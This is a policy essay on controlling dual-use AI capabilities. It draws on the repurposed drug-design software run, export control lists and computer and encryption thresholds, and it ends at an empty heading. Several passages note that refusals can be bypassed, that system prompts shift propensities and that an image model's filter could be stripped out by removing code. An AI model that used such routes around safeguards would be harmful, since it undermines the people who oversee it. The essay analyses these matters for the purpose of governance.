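# Controlling general AI capabilities that serve both benign and harmful uses

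## What does it mean to control a capability?

Capability-based control of artificial intelligence (AI) means restricting a model because of what it can do, or a measurable proxy for that, rather than because of what a particular person has done with it. A developer does this by withholding a model that is good at breaking into computers, and a government could do it by requiring a licence to export such a model. The abilities that worry people are often the ones that make a model useful. Software that finds security flaws helps both engineers who want to repair them and intruders who want to exploit them, and skill in biology or chemistry likewise has both benign and harmful uses.

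Drug research provided an early and unusually clear case of a capability that serves both benign and harmful uses. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses AI software to propose molecules that might become medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse such software, which its scientists said they had never considered. To prepare, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues changed the software to reward predicted toxicity, which it normally penalised. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that it generated 40,000 toxic candidates within hours. Some were known chemical weapons and many were new. The team made none of them, and published an account in 2022 as a warning. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems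 Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina said the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

Not everyone found this alarming. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that fear of AI-designed chemical agents was unreasonable, given how many chemical agents already exist. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may not be possible in practice. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of AI in cancer drug design, notes that the demonstration showed how easily someone can redirect such software, but not that the particular molecules were toxic, since nobody made or tested them. That seems right, and the ease of redirection is enough to raise the problem of control. The company could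 not have made its software safe by removing its ability to predict toxicity, because the software needs that ability to avoid toxic molecules.

### Capability, propensity and permission

Strictly, a capability is something a model can do when someone competently tries to get it to. Competence matters because a test with poor instructions or without the right tools can miss a skill the model has. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities come in degrees and hold under specific conditions. The concept is also less settled than its popularity with regulators suggests. When Harding and Sharadin examined it as philosophers in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), public money and regulatory attention were already going into measuring capabilities, but what it means to have one had received little scrutiny.

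A general capability, such as coding or scientific reasoning, improves performance on many different tasks. Urbina's software was narrower. It designed molecules, and the harmful run required one deliberate reversal. A general-purpose model can write code, explain genetics and plan a project, and it has no single function that someone would have to reverse to misuse it, or that a developer could guard. Its skills are linked by transfer, which means that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Transfer is a large part of why such models are useful, since nobody could train them separately on every job they end up doing.

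Dual-use items are goods, software or technology that have civilian uses as well as military or other harmful ones. Capabilities can be dual-use too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which is about AI systems that carry out research, notes that a system able to identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy.

A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) counts biases, stylistic preferences and value alignment as propensities, and reports that measuring them alongside capabilities predicts a model's performance better than measuring capabilities alone. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also distinguishes the two. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to look for sources of risk in a model's propensities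 as well as its capabilities.

The distinction between capability and propensity matters for control because a developer can change a propensity without changing the capability. Training a model to refuse certain requests does this, so a user who gets around the refusal can still use the capability. Some propensities are very easy to shift. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a procedure that shifts a model along a scale from −3 to +3 using only system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A propensity that instructions can shift that far makes a weak safeguard, though some are presumably harder to shift than others.

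Permission is a separate matter. It concerns what a developer or a government allows people to do with a model. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model highly skilled at computer security, but did not release it to the public. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, a dozen launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and more than 40 other organisations could use it for defensive work. Restricting access did not change what the model was capable of. Permission can also vary by subject. Anthropic reported that its Fable 5 model performed about as well on security tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because separate screening systems detected such requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. It reported much higher scores for its Mythos 5 model.

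### Where a control can act

A controller can intervene at several points between a model's development and its use. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes most of them, and *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) examines how much trustworthy information the controller has at some of them. These points differ considerably in what the controller needs to know.

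- Training data comes first. A developer can leave material out before training begins, as OpenAI did when it filtered violent and sexual images from the data for its image generator DALL-E 2. The developer has to know in advance which examples teach the harmful skill, and also that the model will not pick it up from what remains. That is plausible for a type of picture. It is much less plausible for a skill that rests on ordinary programming.

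- Once a model exists, the developer can try to remove knowledge from it, a process that researchers call unlearning. This requires knowing where in the model the skill resides and what else depends on it. Drawing on earlier research, Wybitul reports that capabilities are hard to define, hard to trace to particular data and hard to remove without side effects, and that many unlearning methods mask knowledge instead of erasing it.

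- The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds a copy can run the model and alter it. Before releasing them, the controller needs to know how dangerous the model is and could become in other hands, because nobody can reliably call the copies back. Safeguards that travel with the weights are fragile. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, Anderljung and Hazell note that a user could disable the safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

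- A developer that keeps the weights can still offer access through an interface, and can limit it to certain groups or withdraw it later. Here the controller has to judge which groups have a good use for the model and can keep it secure. It need not foresee every question they will put.

- Screening can act on single requests. A safeguard classifier, a separate system that reads what goes into or comes out of a model, blocks some of it or sends it elsewhere. To do this well it needs to recognise the subject and also the purpose. Early filters stumbled over the subject: DALL-E 2 once balked at a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Better classifiers can cure that kind of mistake. Purpose is harder, because the words of a request may not contain it.

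- Finally, a control can depend on the user. A provider can check identity, employer or professional certification, and give vetted people what it blocks for everyone else, an arrangement known as trusted access. The provider has to know who the person is, and it has to be right that the credential says something about what the person will do.

Controls at the first three points apply before there is any particular user, so they can respond only to the capability or to a guess about it. Controls on requests and users come later and can use more information. They also depend on what happens at the earlier points, since a provider that has given away the weights can no longer insist on screening anyone.

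Some controls act on what a wrongdoer needs besides the model. Anderljung and Hazell observe that much of the export regime around the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts access to chemicals and their precursors rather than to information about toxicity. Anyone who wanted to hurt people with Urbina's molecules would have to get past those restrictions. But Urbina's team warned that many companies offer chemical synthesis and that few checks would stop one of them from making a new toxic agent.

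### The argument in premises

The difficulty with controlling the capability itself can be put as a short argument.

1. A control on a capability restricts every use of that capability.
2. Harmful and harmless uses need the same capability.
3. Nothing else that the controller can observe tells the harmful uses from the harmless ones.
4. Therefore the control either blocks harmless uses or permits harmful ones.

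Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, since a model that cannot write a working attack cannot write one for a defender who wants to test a repair. Given premise 2, any control strict enough to stop the attacker also stops the defender, and premise 3 rules out exceptions for the right people or purposes. Bengio and colleagues describe this result in computer security, where safeguards that refuse all security questions can hamper the people defending systems. Loosening the safeguards helps both defenders and attackers.

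Premises 2 and 3 are claims about the world, and either could turn out false.

The second premise may be true of one pair of tasks and false of another. In security work, vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software, and exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that its success rate at developing exploits unaided was close to zero. That model had the defensive skill largely without the offensive one. The gap did not last, as an experiment on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser showed. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when the team repeated the experiment.

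The cause of that jump is disputed. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that they did not explicitly train the model for these skills. They say the skills emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an outside researcher's essay, suggests that targeted training was probably the main cause. If so, a developer could perhaps skip that training and keep most of the coding skill, an option that does not exist if Anthropic's staff are right. Their account deserves more weight because they know what they trained the model on and the essayist is guessing, but "did not explicitly train" leaves room for training that helped a great deal without having security as its stated aim. One model's history cannot settle the question, and experiments that measure transfer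 between tasks provide more direct evidence.

Wybitul disputes the third premise, arguing that the missing information exists but safety systems check the wrong place for it. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might type the same question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and either could invent an explanation for asking. An attacker can also break a plainly harmful request into a series of questions that each look routine. Reading the text more closely will not fix these problems. Wybitul would have the system check for a government-issued biosafety certificate before it answers, because a certificate is much harder to fake than an explanation typed into a chat.

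More information becomes available when someone tries to act on an answer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends checking users and their purposes, having suppliers screen orders for materials, and requiring a human to authorise high-risk experiments. It also warns that people can get around access controls, classifiers make errors, and human review can become perfunctory. Premise 3 might therefore be false in principle but still hold often enough in practice to cause trouble. How often it holds is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between biology, where professional certification exists, and programming, where anyone may do serious work without a licence.

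The argument's premises, even if all true, establish only that restriction has a drawback, not that it is a mistake. Anderljung and Hazell accept that limits on capabilities may reduce legitimate use more than they reduce misuse, but still think limits are warranted where the potential harm is high, other measures are inadequate, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

States faced a version of this problem long before AI. An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. Many of these items are dual-use, including some on the common list that states maintain under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Officials deciding whether to license the export of a machine tool that could be used in a car factory or a weapons plant have had to rely on its technical features, its buyer and its declared purpose. A controller of AI has to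 work with much the same kinds of evidence.

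## How do states decide what goes on a dual-use control list?

A dual-use control list consists of technical descriptions, and an exporter whose product matches one normally needs a licence. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) cites an early version of the dual-use concept from the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who sorted goods into those useful only in war, those of no use in war, and a difficult third category useful in both war and peace. A 1909 declaration on naval war turned this scheme into three lists, but each state could move goods to a stricter list on its own, and during the First World War almost all trade became contraband.

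Modern control lists descend from those of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and six allies set up in 1950 to keep strategic goods from the communist states. CoCom could block its members' sales. If France wanted to sell a listed computer to China, it needed CoCom's approval as well as its own licence. But the members never agreed on what the list was for. In its more confrontational periods, the United States wanted to withhold anything that would strengthen the Soviet economy, on the grounds that military power rests on an economic base. Most European members wanted to withhold only technology that contributed directly and significantly to military strength. When the European view prevailed, the lists often became longer, because a narrow description takes more words than a broad one.

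CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 founding states (Molnár, 2026, *General Debate Statement*), including Russia. It now has 42 members, including the United States, Ukraine, India and nearly all EU states, but not China.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a munitions list and a dual-use list, and then each applies its own law. Unlike CoCom, the arrangement has no declared target and does not approve exports. According to the World Trade Organization, its decisions require consensus and are politically binding. Under the founding text, adopted in July 1996, members "will control all items" on both lists (Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996). Practice has been looser. Evans reported in 2014 that Russia and Ukraine regarded the dual-use list as a reference list, not a control list.

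### From a proposal to a law

Only a member state can propose a change, but the idea often starts with someone else, such as a licensing officer who notices that companies keep misreading an entry, or a firm that complains it needs a licence for something its foreign competitors sell freely. The proposal form has thirteen sections, including a technical justification and an account of foreign availability. Evans quotes a 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, whose sponsors argued that small, battery-powered lasers had become a viable way to make a portable weapon that dazzles people and is hazardous to the naked eye at hundreds of metres or more.

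States usually submit their proposals in early March, about sixty in an average year. An Expert Group of national officials negotiates the wording. Companies can send specialists only as part of a national delegation, and the specialists must represent the state's interests. If the group cannot agree quickly, it forms a technical working group, which looks for a parameter and a value for it that every government can accept. By an unwritten rule, a proposal can stay under discussion for at most three years. The remaining proposals go to the plenary, a two-day meeting of all members that usually takes place in December. Any member can block a change there, and Evans notes that several have vetoed all changes in a given year to make a larger political point.

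The plenary's decision has no legal force until governments write it into their own law. Some use the Wassenaar lists directly, so a change takes effect at once, while others need most of a year to translate it and fit it into a different structure. The EU is one of the slower ones. Its November 2025 update drew on the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The regulation containing the new list, the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025), is dated 8 September 2025 and took effect on 15 November, when it became directly binding in every member state. A proposal that entered the process in March 2024 would therefore have taken about twenty months to bind an exporter in France. That delay may be tolerable for lasers, but AI capabilities can change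 much faster. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out within a few months of each other and differed sharply at writing exploits.

Listed items can still be exported under a licence. Evans expects that most licence applications succeed, and how closely officials look depends on the item. Under the voluntary practices in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018), a general licence can let a company ship ordinary listed goods to a group of countries in any quantity. For the most sensitive items, officials should take each case separately and consider whether the quantity and technical level fit the buyer's stated purpose. The premise that a control on a capability restricts every use of it therefore fits a ban better than a licensing system. The list determines which exports an official examines, and the official, who has information about the buyer, can approve the harmless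 ones. Honest buyers still have to wait, and the official can be wrong about them.

### Reading an entry

Item 6.A.2.a.3.f on the dual-use list covers a kind of heat-sensing detector. The 6 stands for the category of sensors and lasers, and the A for equipment and components (other letters stand for test equipment, materials, software and technology). The remaining characters mark successively narrower headings. Evans reproduces the text, which breaks down as follows.

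- The item is a "focal plane array", a grid of tiny infrared detectors that does the job of the sensor chip in a camera. The entry covers only arrays of microbolometer material, whose electrical properties change as infrared radiation warms it.

- The numerical parameter is the wavelength to which the detectors respond, from 8,000 to 14,000 nanometres. People and vehicles give off much of their heat radiation in this range. The entry specifies an "unfiltered" response, presumably so that a manufacturer cannot escape control by putting a filter in front of the detector.

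- Two exclusions are part of the description itself. The array has to be non-"space-qualified" and non-linear, so this entry does not cover detectors qualified for use in space or detectors arranged in a single line.

- Notes can define terms or release particular products. A long-standing note to the related entry on finished thermal cameras releases those that show no more than nine frames a second, which would make a poor gunsight. In another case the members added a note releasing model aircraft from the entry on unmanned aerial vehicles, because the Russian translation would otherwise have covered them. A few entries carry a validity note, which makes them lapse after a set period unless the members act.

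An engineer with the data sheet can apply all of this without knowing who the buyer is, which is deliberate. Under Wassenaar's drafting guidelines, a dual-use entry should use parameters that industry already knows, and drafters should avoid "subjective" controls, which treat an item differently according to its use. The entry is therefore strictly a capability-based control, and it covers the same detector whether it goes into a firefighter's camera or a rifle sight. States consider purpose only at the licensing stage, or through separate end-use rules for items that are on no list.

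Exporters can easily tell whether a precise entry applies to them, but such entries go out of date quickly. Evans also points out that a sufficiently exact description of a sensitive item could serve as a public blueprint for it. Broader entries last longer but leave more work to licensing officers.

### The selection criteria and a general AI model

Under Wassenaar's published criteria, a dual-use item should first be a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities, by which the members mean items on the munitions list. States should then consider whether the item is available outside the membership, whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already controls it. The criteria don't assign weights to these factors or set a minimum score for listing an item.

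The threshold reopens an old dispute within CoCom over whether economic strength is military strength. A general AI model can help a defence ministry with planning, logistics and software, much as it helps an insurance company. Someone who takes the broad view would therefore call the model a key element. On the narrower view, which the wording seems to favour, a government would have to connect the model to particular military items, which would be easier for its hacking skill than for its writing skill.

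Foreign availability is a problem mainly because of China, where companies build capable general models and publish the weights of some of them. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) reports that people in China see the arrangement as hostile and humiliating, and that it has spurred Beijing's drive for self-reliance in defence technology. The test is whether a comparable item exists outside the membership, and the best current model may have no equal there. But the government proposing the entry would have to expect that lead to last through the twenty months the procedure takes.

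Whether states can control a model's export depends on where its weights are. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can turn foreign customers away, and Wassenaar's members agreed in 2001 that transfers of controlled technology pose a risk whatever the medium. It is less clear that a foreigner who queries a model on a domestic server has received an export of it. Once the developer has published the weights, states can no longer control their export.

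The hardest requirement for a general model to meet is a clear and objective specification. Two competent laboratories measuring a physical property such as wavelength should get the same answer. A model's measured capability depends on the tester, so the same model might fall below a threshold in one laboratory and exceed it in another with better tools. An exporter who wanted to avoid a licence would also have a reason to test badly. Drafters would probably turn to something easier to measure, such as training compute, much as CoCom once invented a measure of computer performance for its list.

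The last criterion, overlap with other regimes, poses little obstacle. Those regimes cover nuclear items, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, and a general model does not fit squarely into any of these categories. Even if it did, Wassenaar can list an item that another regime covers when its own purposes require it. A proposal to list an advanced model with closely held weights could therefore satisfy most of the criteria for a while, but its sponsors would have trouble writing the text of the entry.

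### Words that narrow a list

One standard way drafters keep an entry narrow is the phrase "specially designed". Most munitions entries cover things specially designed for military use, so coverage depends on the designer's intention. On the dual-use list the phrase often limits components, so that a part made for a listed machine needs a licence but an ordinary bolt does not. Members were still debating the phrase's meaning when Evans wrote. A general-purpose model is close to the opposite of specially designed. The phrase might cover a version that a contractor had trained further for choosing targets, but it would not cover the underlying model, which supplies most of the capability.

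The list limits its controls on technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, to what is "required". It defines this as only the portion that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. An engine maker might need a licence to share the process that makes its turbine blades heat-resistant, but not to share general workshop knowledge. This works if someone can separate the crucial portion from the rest, which is doubtful in an AI model for the same reasons that make unlearning difficult.

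Other provisions exempt entire classes of software and information. The list does not cover mass-market software, which anyone can buy without restriction and install without much help from the supplier, though encryption has its own rules. Anything in the public domain is also exempt. Under the missile-control regime's definition, which is almost the same as Wassenaar's, software or technology is public if its owner has made it available with no restrictions on passing it on, and copyright does not count as a restriction. Basic scientific research is exempt if its main aim is knowledge of fundamental principles rather than a practical result.

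Under the public-domain exemption, a developer might need a licence to send a model's weights privately to one foreign customer, but not to publish the same weights on the internet. The exemption makes sense for a textbook, because a government gains nothing by licensing what anyone can already read. It makes much less sense where the government wants to prevent publication, so a control-list entry for AI models would probably have to override it.

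### Distinguishability and integration

The selection criteria do not explain why states control some dual-use technologies but fail to control others. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe offer an explanation in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), though they study arms control agreements, not export lists. They argue that nearly all technology is dual-use to some degree, so dual use alone cannot explain the failures. Technologies differ in two properties, each of which creates an information problem.

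Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. The harder it is to tell the two apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Integration makes monitoring riskier for the state being monitored, because an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships also sees whatever else is there. Vaynman and Volpe combine the two properties as follows.

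| | Few, narrow uses | Many uses throughout the economy and the military |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few barriers to agreement (long-range ballistic missiles) | Inspections reveal too much, but states need fewer of them (aircraft, naval vessels) |
| Hard to distinguish | States need intrusive inspections, but can often accept them (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot accept them (drones, cyber weapons, space capabilities) |

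To test the theory, they classified 24 armament technologies and looked at how attempts at arms control had fared. Agreements had failed to emerge for almost every technology in the dead zone. The sample is small, and they classified the technologies themselves, which could have biased the result, but the mechanism is plausible and the failures are real.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the scheme to foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt for particular products. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, considers these models highly integrated, because they combine with many other technologies, and considers their military uses relatively hard to distinguish from civilian ones. A model trained to assist with medical diagnosis could be adapted for battlefield triage, and one that answers customers' questions could be adapted to analyse intelligence. This would put AI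 models in or near the dead zone.

The strongest reason to doubt that placing is that "the AI model" may be the wrong thing to place. Hickey finds that distinguishability varies considerably between a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems built around it and the way those systems are deployed. Computing power is the most promising input to monitor. Military use also requires fitting the model to military hardware and testing it there, and the more that conversion costs, the easier it is to tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe's own theory allows for this, since it treats deployment as one source of distinguishability. In the 1970s, American and Soviet civilian launch centres used the same rocket technology as the missile forces but looked nothing like the silos at isolated missile ranges. If armed forces deployed AI in separate and visible ways, military AI might become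 distinguishable without any change to the models.

That objection is a good one when states are watching each other's forces, but it is weaker against a control list, which applies when an item crosses a border, usually before anyone has deployed it.

But the dead zone is probably less of an obstacle to control lists than to treaties. Drones are in it, and Wassenaar still has an entry for them, though this does not show that the entry has kept drones from anyone. States that agree on what they will sell do not have to inspect a rival's bases, so they avoid most of the risk of revealing secrets. Distinguishing harmful uses from benign ones is still difficult, and a licensing officer has to decide whether a buyer is telling the truth.

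### The list since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Wassenaar Arrangement has needed the consent of two members at war with each other, but it has continued to meet. The plenary at the end of that year was the first since 2019, after a gap caused by the pandemic. *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reports that work on updating the lists "progressed", and the chair's statements for 2023 and 2024 report that members updated them.

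Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement last updated its control lists at their plenary on 3 and 4 December 2025. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes changes to entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The updated lists are still current, according to the Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, and the next plenary is due in December 2026.

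So members can still reach consensus on maintaining the lists, but they have more trouble agreeing to add new and strategically important technology. Outsiders cannot easily see who blocks what, because the working groups' reports are confidential. But Russia can veto any addition, and other members have begun adding items to their national lists without waiting for its agreement. Members generally understand that a national list may include items beyond the agreed lists but may not leave any out.

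The EU took this course in November 2025, when it added emerging technologies to its list on which the multilateral regimes had not agreed. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that this was the first time the EU had done so, and that it put these items in a separate "500" series. An article on the legal site Mondaq notes that the update, which includes quantum technology, brought the EU closer to the United States, where many of these controls already applied. A further update in September 2026 covered equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in advanced chipmaking, along with some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The article reports that this update combined decisions of the regimes with additional commitments that EU states had accepted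 within Wassenaar. The chair's public summary of the 2025 plenary does not mention chipmaking tools, which suggests that they came from the additional commitments, although the summary is not a complete list.

A smaller group of states can act faster and does not have to bargain with Russia. But it leaves more potential suppliers outside the control, so its members have to be more confident that nobody else can make the item. That confidence may be justified for years if the item is a machine that very few companies in the world know how to build, while for an AI model it depends on how quickly developers elsewhere catch up.

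## Can a performance threshold stand in for a dangerous capability?

A government that cannot measure a dangerous capability can control something measurable that tends to go with it, such as a computer's speed, the length of an encryption key or the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Such a proxy threshold meets Wassenaar's requirement for a clear and objective specification, which is otherwise hard to meet for a general AI model. The United States has tried proxy thresholds for all three. Its limits on computers stopped being meaningful because the technology changed. Its limits on key length accurately measured encryption strength, but they failed because banks and spies needed equally strong encryption.

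### Computers

From August 1991 to April 2006, US officials rated computers for export by their "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters took each processor's speed from its specifications and combined the speeds using a formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US licensing agency, told exporters in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) that such a rating has to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and able to produce a single number. Those requirements rule out timing the machine on a real problem. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, pointed out in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher rating therefore meant greater raw speed, not better performance on a given application.

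The United States controlled exports of fast computers because it worried that they would help other countries design weapons, break codes and simulate nuclear explosions. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers of increasing concern, with China, Russia, India and Pakistan in tier 3. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the performance limit above which a sale needed a licence. In the table below, the figures from 1996 onward are for civilian buyers in tier 3. Military buyers there faced lower limits until August 2000.

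| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in a decade because ordinary products kept reaching it. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected a 6,100 MTOPS chip that autumn and an eight-processor machine at 26,000 early the next year, so the president set the limit at 28,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limit, many of these desktops would have needed a licence for export to a civilian buyer in China.

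Buyers could also get around the limit by clustering, or linking many ordinary computers to work on one problem. Clusters built from readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, and no single machine in them needed a licence. An analysis from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". GAO concluded that the whole system was ineffective.

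It is less clear how well a cluster could replace a stand-alone machine. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software people had to do much of the scheduling by hand. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the Defense Department concluded in October 2001 that a cluster did not match a stand-alone machine, while the State Department maintained that clustering had made control impossible. The answer presumably depended on the calculation, since some split easily into separate pieces and others need the processors to exchange data constantly.

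Meanwhile the military uses of a computer at any given speed stayed the same. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report justifying that limit discussed 22 of them. In 2001 the US nuclear weapons agency judged that an effective 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's weapons designers, and within a year the limit was nineteen times that figure. Defense officials told GAO that the market and what the administration believed it could control had determined the new limit. Computers at or below that limit met 98 percent of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

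The auditors didn't think the market had always compelled the government to raise its limits. In 1998, GAO found that the study behind the 1996 relaxation lacked evidence that fast computers had become uncontrollable. It told Congress that tier 3 countries could not yet get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction. Officials based the 190,000 limit on a prediction that ten named companies would soon sell a certain kind of 32-processor server, but by May 2002 only one of them was making it.

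By then the threshold marked the government's guess about which computers it could still keep from anyone, and no longer a level of danger. President Clinton had said as much in January 2001, when he supported ending the controls for lack of a meaningful standard but kept them because a 1998 law required it.

### The metric of 2006

The United States and Japan proposed a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and Wassenaar's members adopted it in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives two main reasons for the change. The old formula counted short, simple operations that cheap chips performed well, which could overstate a machine's scientific power by a factor of two. It also treated off-the-shelf systems as equal to specialised vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole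 row of numbers at once and mattered more for national security.

APP counts only high-precision arithmetic. For a computer with n processors,

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

where R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops, and the new limit was 0.75.

The guide for exporters includes worked examples for two systems built from similar AMD processors, each rated at 0.00156. In a Cray supercomputer the processors' ratings are added together, so the system crosses the limit at about 480 processors, and one with 1,024 is rated at about 1.6, more than twice the limit. The other system is a cluster of four-processor servers joined by ordinary office Ethernet. It gets the rating of a single server, 0.00624, however many servers the owner connects, so it never crosses the limit.

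So the new formula left clustering out. This was practical, since the government could restrict a few specialised machines but not office computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the 0.75 level reflected what Chinese clusters could already do. The control therefore limited one way of buying computing power, not the total that a foreign weapons programme could assemble. The auditors were again dissatisfied. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found no documented reason for choosing 0.75 over other levels. Of the 29 computers that officials had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence.

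### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper has to try the possible keys, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to guess. Key length is a much better measure than MTOPS because anyone can check it and it very closely tracks the capability of interest, which is resistance to eavesdropping.

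For decades the United States treated all encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a separate licence for each sale and had to identify the final customer, a process better suited to weapons dealers than to software companies selling through resellers. Officials first tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength, as calibre might separate hunting rifles from artillery. This failed because, as Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is indistinguishable from one good enough to protect a top-secret message.

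That is partly because a cipher operates on digits regardless of what they mean, and partly because the strength a user needs depends on who might be listening. Banks and foreign ministries have to keep out much the same attackers, including well-funded criminals and foreign intelligence services. If a key is short enough for an American agency to break, other capable attackers can break it too.

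In 1992 the government and RSA Data Security, a software company, agreed on faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. The limit was a poor compromise. A personal computer could crack a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month, too soon for a company protecting its product plans or personnel records. Yet even encryption this weak would have hampered American eavesdroppers if enough people used it, because their equipment had only a fraction of a second to check whether a message was worth recording. It is hard to see what key length would have satisfied both businesses and the eavesdroppers.

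Export controls also limited the supply of strong encryption inside the United States, according to Diffie and Landau. The typical US computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to maintain one version with strong encryption for the domestic market and another with weak encryption for export.

In November 1996 a presidential memorandum (White House, 1996) moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) then allowed companies to export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. The policy was an attempt to avoid the threshold problem by letting companies sell strong encryption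 to everyone while keeping a way for the government to read it.

The rule also removed two of the usual exemptions. Encryption products stayed under control even when comparable products were sold abroad. Encryption software also stayed under control when it was publicly available, on the grounds that the concern was what the software could do rather than any ideas it conveyed. A control on published AI models would need to override the public-availability exemption in the same way. Oddly, the encryption rule still exempted source code printed in a book, though it controlled the same code on a disk. MIT Press had already published the code of an email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, in a typeface that computers could easily scan.

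The government then relaxed the limits quickly. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. By the end of that year the government had dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and allowed much stronger ones for banks, insurers, health companies and online merchants in many countries. On 14 January 2000 it let companies sell encryption of any key length to most non-government customers abroad after a technical review, and to foreign governments as well if it was an ordinary retail product.

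The later rules depended less on strength and more on who was buying and how the product was sold. Officials had accepted that criminals could still buy retail products. The remaining controls applied mostly to specialised sales to foreign governments, where a licensing officer could at least know who the customer was.

### Training compute

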